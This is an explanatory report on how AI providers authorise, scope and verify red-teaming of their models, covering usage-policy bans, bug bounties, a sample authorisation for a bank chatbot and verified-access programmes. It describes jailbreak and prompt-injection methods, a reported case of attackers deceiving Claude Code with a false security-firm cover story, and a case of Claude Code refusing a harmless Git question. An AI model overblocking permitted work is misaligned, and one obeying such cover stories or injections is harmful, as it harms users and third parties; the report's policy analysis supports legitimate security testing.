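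The ban also reduces the number of people jailbreaking only if they know about it and obey it. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) notes that users tend not to read such terms, and cites research showing that privacy policies have become longer and harder to read over the past two decades. Klyman was more hopeful, arguing that most people are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even if enforcement is patchy. Both could be right about different people. Someone who saw a trick on social media probably hasn't read the policy, while a professional researcher probably has and would lose more by being banned. The rule may therefore deter the testers whose findings would be most useful.

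### Published techniques and other people's products

A tester who means no harm can still enable it, because anybody can copy a jailbreak once it is public, and it may work on products the tester never tried. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that, according to researchers at the security company Mindgard, a simple prompt that had worked on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. The prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent images, so people could use it without much skill.

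The risk of reuse is a reason to be careful about publishing a jailbreak, but it applies much less to testing. A researcher can find a jailbreak, tell the provider and keep the prompt private. If reuse were the only concern, a provider could permit testing and forbid people to release working prompts until it had fixed the problem. Banning testing also makes the provider less likely to hear about flaws from people who mean no harm.

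### Legal and reputational risk

Klyman described acceptable use policies as a way for developers to shield themselves from legal liability when people misuse their models. Providers don't describe their policies this way, but other parts of their contracts support the idea. Copilot users agree to cover Microsoft's costs, including lawyers' fees, if their use of the assistant or a breach of its terms leads to a claim. Meta promises to pay certain intellectual property claims against customers of its standard service, but not those that arise because the customer circumvented its guardrails.

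A ban that ignores motive is easier to enforce because the provider has to show only that the user bypassed a safeguard. It may be able to prove that from its own records, but showing that the user also meant harm would be much harder.

Meta's rules for its downloadable models suggest that liability, or at least a general wish to discourage misuse, has some influence. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Llama 4's weights are public, so Meta often has no traffic to monitor and no account to close. The difficulty of telling testers from attackers can't explain the ban in those cases. The *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, an older model, has no such clause.

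The law doesn't explain much of this either. According to Klyman's 2024 account, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies, but not to enforce them. China's rules require providers to act against illegal use, with measures such as warnings and suspensions, but don't require them to ban harmless testing.

Reputation probably matters too, although the evidence is indirect. If a screenshot of offensive output spreads online, the company can say that the user broke its rules to get it. Even if true, this is unlikely to impress readers who see only that a simple prompt got past an expensive product's safeguards.

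### Who gets to examine the product

Critics object that these bans let a company decide who examines its product. The word "unsolicited" in OpenAI's policy makes this especially clear, because OpenAI chooses whom to solicit. A company could choose sympathetic testers, keep them away from its weakest product or ignore a critic's application. Even a company acting in good faith may be reluctant to pay for a report that could embarrass it.

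Some terms protect commercial interests more openly. Developers who use Meta's service need written permission to publish evaluations of it to promote a competing product. Klyman also noted that companies can negotiate private contracts that allow uses that the public policy forbids. If providers authorise testers in the same way, outsiders may not know who has permission or what they had to promise in return.

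Providers can fairly reply that their bans don't rule out all independent testing, because permission is available. Anthropic, Cohere and SpaceXSI mention it in their rules, OpenAI considers exceptions case by case, and bug bounties pay outsiders to look for flaws. Cohere also says it encourages responsible safety research and invites researchers to get in touch.

Offering permission is a poor answer to the complaint about control, because the company still decides who gets it. When OpenAI reviews a request, it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. These criteria are sensible, but the policy doesn't oblige OpenAI to approve a competent critic who meets them. The detection argument requires only that someone list the testers before they start, which doesn't take that much discretion. An independent body could choose the names, or the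 provider could publish its criteria and explain its refusals.

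## What does written authorisation for red-teaming contain, and who grants it?

A provider's written authorisation has to record what each tester may do, to which system and until when, because someone permitted to jailbreak one model in March may not be permitted to attack another in May. Penetration testers have long written such records, which they call rules of engagement.

### Rules of engagement for a network

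NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008, includes a template. It has a place for the names of all the testers and of the client's staff they can call. It covers the dates and hours of the test, where the testers will connect from, and what equipment they will use, so that the client's staff can tell their machines from an intruder's. It lists the systems the testers may attack and, on an "exclude list", the systems they must leave alone. A hospital might exclude its patient monitors.

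The remaining parts cover permitted techniques, data handling, reporting, and when to stop the test and how to restart it. At a minimum, the leader of the test team and a senior manager at the client sign the document. The manager's signature matters because an engineer who requests a test may not have the authority to approve it.

### What dispute each term prevents

Most of these terms carry over to tests of AI models, but some need changing.

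If a provider suspends an account for requesting forty exploits overnight and a security firm says the account belongs to one of its testers, the provider can check this quickly when the authorisation names the testers and their accounts. If it names only the firm, the account might belong to a tester, a colleague acting outside the test or a thief with a stolen password. To make this check easier, Anthropic's public bug bounty requires participants to register with an email address from HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, and to include their HackerOne handle in every request. NIST also advises testers to log each command with the time and the tester's name. The log can also protect testers by showing that they didn't cause a fault that happened during the test.

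An authorisation to red-team a model should give the product, the model version and the safeguards in use. A model's name doesn't show which safeguards surround it, whereas a network address is usually enough to identify a machine. Without these details, a tester may report a jailbreak that the provider can't reproduce. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays for jailbreaks, gives participants free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers. They may use this copy only for authorised red-teaming.

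A system's web address doesn't always show who owns it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that belong to other companies, even if they sit under an Anthropic domain. A tester who assumed the policy covered everything under the domain could attack a contractor's system without the contractor's consent.

Rules about methods usually limit how far testers may go after they succeed. Microsoft forbids them to exploit a flaw beyond an initial proof that it exists. This limit suits a faulty login page, where one successful entry proves the flaw, but not a universal jailbreak, which testers can prove only by collecting answers to many harmful requests. A tester might regard thirty such answers as evidence, while the provider might regard them as stockpiling. Anthropic prevents this dispute by giving participants a fixed list of harmful biology questions, which limits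 the kind of harm they may test and sets how many answers they need.

The authorisation also needs dates, partly because a provider may change its rules during a test. ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's current usage policy to November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's took effect eight days later. Somebody who tested both companies' models throughout November would have worked under two policies from each. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), express permissions in existing agreements still apply. Anthropic can change its public bounty at any time, but the old version still covers flaws reported before the change.

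Findings from any security test need careful handling because a list of a network's flaws would also help an attacker. NIST recommends encrypting the findings, limiting who can read them and agreeing in advance how to destroy them. Some clients cut off outside testers' access once the final report is in. When a model is tested, its answers may themselves be dangerous, for example if they contain a working exploit, so it should be clear who is responsible for deleting them. The provider needs the prompts to reproduce and fix the jailbreak but may need only a few of the answers, so it makes sense for the authorisation to treat prompts and answers separately.

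The interests of testers and providers differ most over publication. A tester may want to present a jailbreak at a conference, while the provider may prefer to keep it secret. Anthropic's rules vary by programme. In its public bounty for software flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them only to wait for written confirmation. In its jailbreak bounty, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need express consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever they submit.

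In its public bounty terms, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws elsewhere, but the jailbreak bounty's published terms contain no such promise. Jailbreaks sometimes work on several companies' models, so under the stricter rule a participant who found one might need Anthropic's consent to warn another provider.

Conditions for stopping prevent arguments about what a tester should have done when something went wrong. Microsoft tells people who come across someone else's data to stop immediately, notify the company and delete the data. NIST's template also covers what to do if there is a real attack during the test, which the client's staff might otherwise mistake for part of the exercise. In a test of an AI agent, it would also be sensible to stop if the agent acted outside the test environment.

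Finally, someone must be able to withdraw permission. Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt an attack even if it is part of a valid test. This is reasonable, because staff who see an attack in progress can't always wait for paperwork. But an unlimited right to interrupt would also let a provider end a test that was about to embarrass it. A tester with some bargaining power could ask for a written reason, payment for work already done and the right to report anything found before the test ended.

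### Routes to permission

How much of this a tester can negotiate depends on the route.

| Route | Who can use it | Who sets the terms | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Government institutes and private evaluators | Both sides | Results are often confidential |
| Bounty by application or invitation | People the provider accepts | Provider | Non-disclosure, set questions |
| Public bounty | Anyone who follows its rules | Provider | Often excludes jailbreaks |
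| Sponsored contest | Anyone who enters | Host and sponsors | Covers only the contest's own environments |
| Case-by-case exception | One approved partner | Provider | Covers one use under set conditions |
| Standing permission | Anyone | Provider | Covers only the tester's own accounts and systems |

Contracts give evaluators the deepest access. SecureBio could test an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers off, which the public could not do. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, and Kahn reports that the company vets participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. Governments have a separate route. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said it would give designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026). An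 evaluator with a contract can negotiate over publication and withdrawal, but it may not push very hard if it depends on the provider for access or income.

Bounty programmes that take applications admit more people, but participants can't change the terms. Anthropic's programme began as invitation-only and now takes applications continuously. Its top reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and is now $35,000. Participants also get free access to the model, which is valuable given FAR.AI's estimate of what a search for a universal jailbreak would cost in prompts.

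In a sponsored contest, the organiser obtains consent for everyone who enters. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes in Gray Swan's autumn contest on indirect injection, so entrants didn't have to approach each company. The permission covers only the simulated environment, not trying a winning attack on a stranger's real browser agent. Gray Swan also invites its best performers to work on tests for clients, so contests can lead to contracts. Kahn reports that one top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne, so technical credentials weren't essential, at least when the targets were simple chatbots.

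Case-by-case exceptions are the hardest route to assess from outside. OpenAI says that approved uses may require written terms and that an exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. A university lab's exception therefore wouldn't cover a colleague at another university or a different project at the same lab. The only example in OpenAI's policy is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement, so a safety researcher can infer little from it about the chances of approval. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* describes allowing selected government agencies to use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis, but not allowing anyone to jailbreak it.

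Microsoft's standing permission requires no application. Its rules of engagement encourage people to try "to break out of AI system boundaries", including by bypassing restrictions in a system prompt. They must do this in their own tenant (their separate area of Microsoft's cloud) or on systems they have explicit authorisation to test. But Microsoft adds that the terms of each service still apply, and its terms for the consumer version of Copilot forbid jailbreaking. A person using Copilot at home could reasonably think that the company had both encouraged and banned the same test, while a business customer's position is much clearer.

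### What the bounties leave out

A bounty's scope determines which attacks a provider will pay for. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, pays for indirect injections that work at least half the time but excludes even a jailbreak that works every time.

OpenAI doesn't give its reasons directly, but its other conditions suggest them. It may also reward flaws outside its listed categories if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Injections against an agent often meet both conditions, because they have an identifiable victim and the company may be able to fix the problem by changing what the agent can do. In a jailbreak, the user asked for the output, and blocking one prompt leaves many variants. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that a search engine would find. Google (2023) had a similar exclusion for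 harmful answers already available online.

Requiring an injection to work half the time makes reports easier to check, but a researcher who finds a less reliable attack has no assurance that OpenAI will pay for it, even though the attack could still be dangerous when repeated.

OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for more serious jailbreaks, and researchers can apply to join them. Past campaigns covered biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The company presumably keeps them private to avoid offering the public money to extract advice on biological weapons.

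Google launched its current AI bounty in October 2025. Two of its managers admitted that under the previous one "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google doesn't think a bounty is "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google wants people to report these inside the product, with details of the model and the context.

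This reason is more persuasive for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. An injected email that deletes a victim's files does much more than produce bad content. Google seems to allow for this by defining its scope partly by effects. It pays for attacks that change a victim's account or data or leak sensitive information, so an injection that does any of these would presumably qualify, whatever it is called.

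Anthropic has separate programmes for different kinds of flaw. Its public bounty covers infrastructure and code, and directs people with jailbreaks to another email address. Its jailbreak bounty covers universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. In July 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

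| Programme | Jailbreaks | Highest reward announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Out of scope; some private campaigns | None given |
| OpenAI, security | Not its subject | $172,000 with bonuses |
| Google, AI products | Out of scope | $30,000 with bonuses |
| Anthropic, infrastructure and code | Out of scope | None given |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal, biological | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Cyber | None given |

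Finding ordinary software flaws can pay far more than finding jailbreaks, so someone skilled at both has a financial reason to look for software flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its main products, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones.

An out-of-scope finding earns nothing, and the test that produced it may also have been forbidden. Anthropic welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks from anyone, but somebody who looks for one without authorisation has probably broken its usage policy. An invitation to report a flaw is therefore weaker than permission to search for it. Testers should look for words that permit the search, which are separate from any safe harbour, a promise about what the company will do afterwards.

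### A bank, a reseller and a model

Permission is more complicated when several companies supply one product. For example, a bank might want to hire a security firm to attack its new chatbot before launch. The chatbot answers questions about accounts and can cancel lost cards. It runs on Anthropic's Claude, which the bank buys through OpenRouter, an intermediary that provides access to many companies' models.

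The security firm needs more than the bank's consent, even though the bank owns the chatbot, because the firm will send its attacks through OpenRouter's service to Anthropic's model, and both companies have rules about that. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* forbids customers to red-team any model without prior approval, including by prompt injection or jailbreaking. It explains that most providers' terms don't support red-teaming. Anthropic's usage policy applies to people who reach Claude through resellers or use a product built on it, so the security firm is bound by the policy even if it has never opened an account with Anthropic.

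| Test | Bank's permission | OpenRouter's | Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for flaws in the bank's login page | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Check that the chatbot quotes fees correctly | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Talk the chatbot out of the bank's instructions | Needed | Needed | Probably needed |
| Hide instructions in a document the chatbot reads | Needed | Needed | Probably needed |
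| Get the model to write an exploit | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The login page doesn't involve the model, so only the company that hosts the website might have further requirements. Cloud companies are fairly relaxed about this. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* lets customers test their own systems on listed Amazon cloud services without prior approval. Microsoft dropped its approval requirement for Azure, its cloud service, in 2017. An outside firm still needs written authorisation from the customer, and Microsoft won't grant it on the customer's behalf. If Microsoft's systems flag the test as abuse, the firm can respond with that document. The rules can vary by country, though, and in China, Azure customers have to submit an approval form at least seven days ahead.

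Cloud companies can accept a customer's consent because they can separate one customer's machines from another's. The bank's instructions and Anthropic's refusal training are harder to separate because both influence the same answer, so a prompt designed to defeat one may also defeat the other.

This is why Anthropic's permission is only "probably" needed for the middle tests. Anthropic's ban covers guardrails "established within our products", and the bank could argue that its system prompt is its own guardrail, which it can authorise anyone to attack. That seems a fair reading, but Anthropic's detectors may flag the tests anyway, so it would be safer to ask the company beforehand than to risk a suspension. The last test clearly targets Anthropic's safeguards, which the bank has no authority to waive.

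To get OpenRouter's approval, the bank must email a description of the project, the models and providers, the types of attack and the expected timeline. A decision generally takes five business days. Penalties for testing without approval can include a ban by the provider or from the whole platform, which could leave the bank's customers without the chatbot. A setting that stops providers from keeping data wouldn't hide the test, because some classifiers scan prompts as they pass through.

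OpenRouter's approval may not satisfy Anthropic, whose policy requires authorisation "from Anthropic". OpenRouter says its approval lets it coordinate with providers and prevent the customer's account from being flagged, but it doesn't claim it can waive their rules. The bank should therefore ask for written confirmation that Anthropic has agreed, and check that the agreement covers the security firm as well as the bank. That check would matter even more if the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, because OpenAI's exceptions cover only the partner it has approved.

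The bank should also check that the reseller has permission to resell. Since November 20, companies have needed OpenAI's approval before giving others direct access to its models, although a business that builds a chatbot on one of them doesn't need it. A reseller without this approval cannot authorise tests.

Using a large cloud company instead of OpenRouter would raise similar problems. Microsoft classes the Anthropic models it offers as "Non-Microsoft Products", so its general encouragement to attack AI systems probably doesn't amount to permission from Anthropic. On Amazon's service, getting access to another company's model can include accepting that company's licence. AWS says this now happens automatically in the background, so a bank could be bound by terms that nobody there has read. Even users with verified access would still need to ask for permission, because Anthropic's usage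 policy applies in full to those the company has approved for security work.

Contracts can require testing as well as restrict it. Under the *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, Microsoft promises to cover certain copyright claims only if the customer has tested its own product, for example by red-teaming, for output that reproduces other people's material. A bank that wanted this protection would have to test its chatbot and keep the results.

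### A draft in plain words

The bank's authorisation could be quite short. The names, dates and numbers below are invented.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Permission | The bank allows Northgate Security to test its chatbot on these terms. Testing starts only when OpenRouter and Anthropic have both agreed in writing. |
| Testers | Only Mina Okafor and Paul Reyes may test, using the two accounts listed here. |
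| System | They may attack the test copy of the chatbot, which holds invented customers. They will record the model version and safeguards each day. They may not attack the live chatbot or the bank's payment systems. |
| Methods | They may type prompts and plant instructions in documents they have written. They may send up to 2,000 messages a day. They may not deceive staff or try to overload the service. |
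| Kinds of harm | They may try to obtain false interest rates, invented customers' details and card cancellations. They may not ask for weapons, malware or other material that Anthropic's safeguards block. |
| Dates | February 8 to 19, 2027. A change in anyone's general policies does not end this permission early. |
| Dangerous output | They will encrypt all results, share them only with the people listed here, and delete them 30 days after the final report. |
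| Reporting | They will report any flaw that could expose money or personal data within four hours, and everything else by March 5. |
| Publication | They may describe a flaw publicly once the bank has fixed it, or after 90 days, but may not publish working prompts. |
| Stopping | They will stop if they see a real customer's data, reach a system outside the test or suspect a real attack. They will resume when the bank's contact agrees in writing. |
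| Withdrawal | The bank, OpenRouter or Anthropic may end the test by phone at any time, and will then give a reason in writing. The testers may still report what they have found. |

A director of the bank and the head of the test team would sign it. OpenRouter and Anthropic could sign too, but they are more likely to send their own approvals, which may have narrower terms. For instance, Anthropic might allow only one of the methods or refuse the 90-day limit on secrecy. The firm has to follow the strictest version of each term, so the bank should compare the documents before testing begins.

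The draft leaves out jailbreaks for weapons or malware. The bank needs to know whether a customer can cancel someone else's card, and it has little to learn from these jailbreaks. Preventing them is mainly Anthropic's job, and including them would make approval harder to get.

It can test part of that without asking OpenRouter or Anthropic for permission. The firm can disconnect Claude and write the commands that a hijacked chatbot might send, such as an order to cancel another customer's card. If the bank's code carries out the order, the bank has found a serious flaw.

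## How does a provider check that a tester is authorised?

Providers do most of their checking before a conversation starts and attach the result to an account, because the model has no good way to tell whether a signed authorisation pasted into the conversation is genuine.

### A claim anyone can type

Suppose Mina Okafor, one of the invented testers in the bank's authorisation, tells a model that she works for Northgate Security and has permission to write an exploit. The model might search the web and confirm that the firm exists, but it couldn't tell Okafor from a thief using her name. The thief could also forge an authorisation letter.

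How much a claim should count depends on how much more often honest people make it than dishonest people do:

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of testers who make the claim ÷ share of attackers who make it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 genuine testers and 100 attackers ask for the same exploit. If 90% of the testers and 80% of the attackers say they have permission, that makes 18 testers and 80 attackers. Testers make up 18% of the people who claim permission, compared with 17% of everyone who asked. If the provider checks documents instead, and 80% of the testers pass but only 1% of the attackers do, then 16 of the 17 people who pass are testers. The document check is far more informative, but it turns away four genuine testers.

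Attackers have posed as authorised testers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, investigated it for about ten days and closed the accounts.

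The story was well chosen because real security firms make the same requests. Biologists' requests are just as easy to imitate. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic says bad actors present dangerous requests as ordinary research.

### What providers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message, and to choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. For less dangerous requests, a stated reason can change how Claude should respond. Anthropic adds that people who lie to get help take on part of the responsibility for what follows.

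Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It needs less proof when the message asks it to be more careful, since acting on a false claim would then do little harm.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, text in a user's message has only the user's authority, even if it claims to be from OpenAI. In one example from the 2025 version, a user pastes a supposed OpenAI announcement that models must now answer questions about illegal activities, and the recommended reply is to refuse.

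Operators can provide better evidence. A hospital whose staff have to log in can tell the model that its users are clinicians, and the provider knows which hospital made the claim. The model still can't check the claim, but the provider can hold the hospital responsible if it is false.

### From an application to an account

Verified access programmes check people before they send sensitive requests. Suppose the bank also hires Northgate to break into its ordinary computer network, and Northgate wants Claude to write the exploits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1's safeguards send such requests to the company's Opus models, which have their own cyber safeguards. Northgate would therefore apply for the middle of the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

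An administrator at the firm would provide its legal name, address and registration number, and show a government-issued photo ID. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. The firm then has to prove that it does this kind of work. A testing accreditation is enough, and so is a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a client reference or similar document from the past year. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

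Northgate must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its own devices and restricts outgoing network connections. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.

This approval would cover only work on Northgate's own systems. Because the bank is a client, Northgate needs another approval to use Claude for it. Under what Anthropic calls a managed service, Northgate's staff would operate the model and give the bank finished reports. The bank could not prompt the model or see its raw answers.

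After approval, the administrator assigns the access to a workspace, a separate area of the firm's account with its own members, and adds the testers. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that a programme applies only to the workspaces an organisation assigns to it. An exploit request from that workspace meets looser safeguards than the same request from a workspace outside the programme, so the classifier doesn't have to determine from the prompt whether the sender is an authorised tester.

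OpenAI says that even after it approves someone for its Daybreak programme, the looser safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them and the user turns them on for a request.

Anthropic also requires members to let it keep their data, so that it can look for misuse after granting access. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, can't join yet because Bedrock doesn't let people review the automated safety flags. Some organisations that Anthropic has already excused from its retention rules can still join. They don't leave the usual records, so their original vetting has to be better.

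### What the programmes loosen

Both companies have a tier for defensive security work, a higher tier for authorised attacks on computer systems, and a separate programme for biology. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers applicants' biosafety and security controls as well as what they plan to do.

| Programme | Who can apply | What it loosens | What remains restricted |
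|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Developing exploits and offensive tools |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Tests of systems such as power grids | Destructive attacks, extortion |
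| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists | Professional biology research with Mythos | Work covered by its other safeguards, such as cyber attacks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individual adults | Defensive work on some general models | Specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploits, with access to cyber models | GPT-6 Cyber, without separate approval |
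| OpenAI, life sciences | Customers, through an account representative | More detailed answers on dual-use biology | Help with weapons |

Anthropic forbids some activities in all three of its cyber tiers, including denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and election interference. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent, though this will catch only attackers who admit their intent.

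Keeping some requests blocked limits the damage when a check fails. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and uses them alongside its other safeguards. Separating access by subject also limits the damage, because a criminal who gets through Anthropic's cyber checks still faces the standard biology safeguards.

OpenAI also requires more trust for stronger models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but users need Daybreak Red to reduce them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals therefore can't get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest models through the normal application.

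### A model for vetted users only

Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, requires approval, and customers can't get access to it through a prompt. But jailbreaking Fable could give them much the same abilities without approval, so restricting Mythos protects the public only as well as Fable's safeguards do.

Access to Anthropic's Mythos models has widened quickly. According to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only a small group of vetted partners could use Mythos 5 at first. After a suspension under US export controls, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. It also limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations at launch. An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

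This is a smaller relaxation than it sounds, because the safeguards on Mythos now depend on the tier. An individual with Defense Access can use the same model as a penetration testing firm but should expect more refusals. But a two-day review can't be nearly as thorough as the early selection of partners, and Anthropic is relying on the remaining safeguards to compensate.

### Sensitive work and attacks on safeguards

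Verified access lets a professional do sensitive work with fewer blocks, but it does not authorise them to attack the safeguards behind those blocks. That requires separate authorisation to red-team the model, which does not grant verified access.

If Northgate has Red Team Access and approval to work for clients, Okafor can ask Claude for an exploit to use on the bank's network. Claude may still refuse, because safeguards sometimes block permitted work, as Anthropic warns members. If Okafor disguises the request as a scene from a novel to get past the refusal, she is jailbreaking Claude, which her approval doesn't permit. She should instead check that she is in the right workspace and that her tier covers the task.

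The reverse is also true. A participant in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may attack its classifiers but can't use that access for laboratory research.

Professionals often need a model's classifiers switched off, while jailbreak testers usually need them on to have something to attack. In a 2025 report, Anthropic described letting some manually vetted users work with models whose output its classifiers did not restrict, so those users could not learn how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks. Government institutes in the United States and Britain tested several versions of the classifiers under agreements with Anthropic before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. But testers sometimes need one layer of safeguards removed to examine the layer beneath it, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

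The programmes' names make the distinction easy to miss. "Red Team Access" and "Daybreak Red" both refer to attacks on computer systems with their owners' permission. So does "red teaming" in Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that lists the activities the company's safeguards will no longer block by default. Someone reading the email quickly could mistake it for an invitation to red-team Claude.

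Providers check whether a tester is authorised partly by looking at where the attack takes place. Anthropic expects bounty participants to try jailbreaks on the copy of the model it gives them, but they could lose their accounts for using the same prompts on the public product. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company "offboards" users who consistently try to jailbreak its model.

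Verified access doesn't authorise an attack on a network either. Okafor still needs the bank's permission for that, and the provider is unlikely to see it. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but its published requirements don't include submitting these approvals. The provider is again trusting a claim it hasn't verified, but it now knows who made the claim and can withdraw their access if the claim turns out to be false.

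### Stolen accounts, shared access and insiders

Account checks establish who owns an account, but a thief with the right credentials looks like the owner. The easiest credential to steal is often an API key, a long password that a program sends with every request. Programmers sometimes publish these keys by accident with their code. Anthropic makes keys for Defense Access expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen one is useful. It will stop accepting these keys altogether on December 15, 2026. Its 2025 report also describes paying outside companies to search forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

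OpenAI says that since October 1, individuals have needed a physical security key to keep their Daybreak access. A thief who tricks someone into revealing a password can't log in without the key. An organisation using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must send its requests from an approved network address.

Sharing is harder to prevent because the owner cooperates. Both companies forbid members to share their access with customers or other outsiders. Anthropic also limits the number of users in its higher tiers, and if an organisation goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. But on Anthropic's Team plan, approval applies to every user, so a small company's bookkeeper may get the same access as its security staff without asking for it.

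A dishonest employee is harder to guard against, because identity checks correctly confirm who they are. Background checks may exclude some people with a record, but Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have done them, so their value depends on each employer's honesty and thoroughness. Small teams and separate workspaces reduce the number of people who could misuse the access. Retained data can help the provider notice misuse, but an insider who normally writes exploits can misuse the access without doing anything that looks unusual, because the only difference may be whose network the exploit is for.

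The whole organisation could also be a front. Requiring a year-old registration will stop criminals who set up a company last week, but a state intelligence service can easily keep a small consultancy going for a year. The consultancy could also earn a CVE credit by finding and reporting a real flaw. These checks would probably have inconvenienced the spies who posed as testers in 2025, but might not have stopped them.

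### Honest users who get blocked

False positives affect people who never thought they needed verification. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about new options in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Claude Code refused, reported an apparent violation of the usage policy and suggested applying to the Cyber Verification Program. Applying is a lot of trouble for one question about Git, so many people will presumably rephrase the question or use another model. Rephrasing could look like an attempt to get around the block.

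People who do apply can be sent to another company that can't yet verify them. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software complains that Claude has become almost unusable through Cursor, a programming tool. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, but the reply on Cursor's forum was that verification was still in development and would go to enterprise customers first. Anthropic now accepts applications through outside platforms if the platform supports the programme.

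Approval for one product doesn't always cover another. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its Claude Console account as separate organisations, and each needs its own application. If a tester uses the unapproved account, the standard safeguards still apply. If that tester then makes a long series of exploit requests, an automated monitor is likely to treat the account like an attacker's. Staff could correct the mistake by finding the approved account, but the tester might lose access in the meantime.

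### Researchers who can't meet the criteria

In the invented example earlier, the document check turned away four of 20 honest testers. In practice, the honest testers turned away are likely to be those who don't have a suitable employer or are in a country the provider doesn't accept.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI takes individual applications for its higher tiers, although OpenAI says some individuals may get Daybreak Red as an exception. An independent researcher can get help confirming a flaw through Anthropic's Defense Access, but developing exploits requires Red Team Access. A researcher who sets up a one-person company might still not qualify, because the company can't have two certified testers and would instead need an accreditation, a recent CVE credit or similar evidence in its own name. A university can apply as an organisation, but Anthropic's evidence list for Red Team Access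 has no category for academic laboratories.

An organisation's country can also affect whether a provider approves it. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons the company may turn an organisation down, including the laws where it operates, the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities to other uses, and the risk that somebody compels the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so foreign applicants must also satisfy another country's officials. Anthropic forbids people in unsupported regions from using even the ordinary version of Claude.

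These criteria are sensible because checking a company's staff and security does little good if its government can order it to hand over the account. But an honest researcher can't do anything about that risk, even with better evidence of skill or good character.

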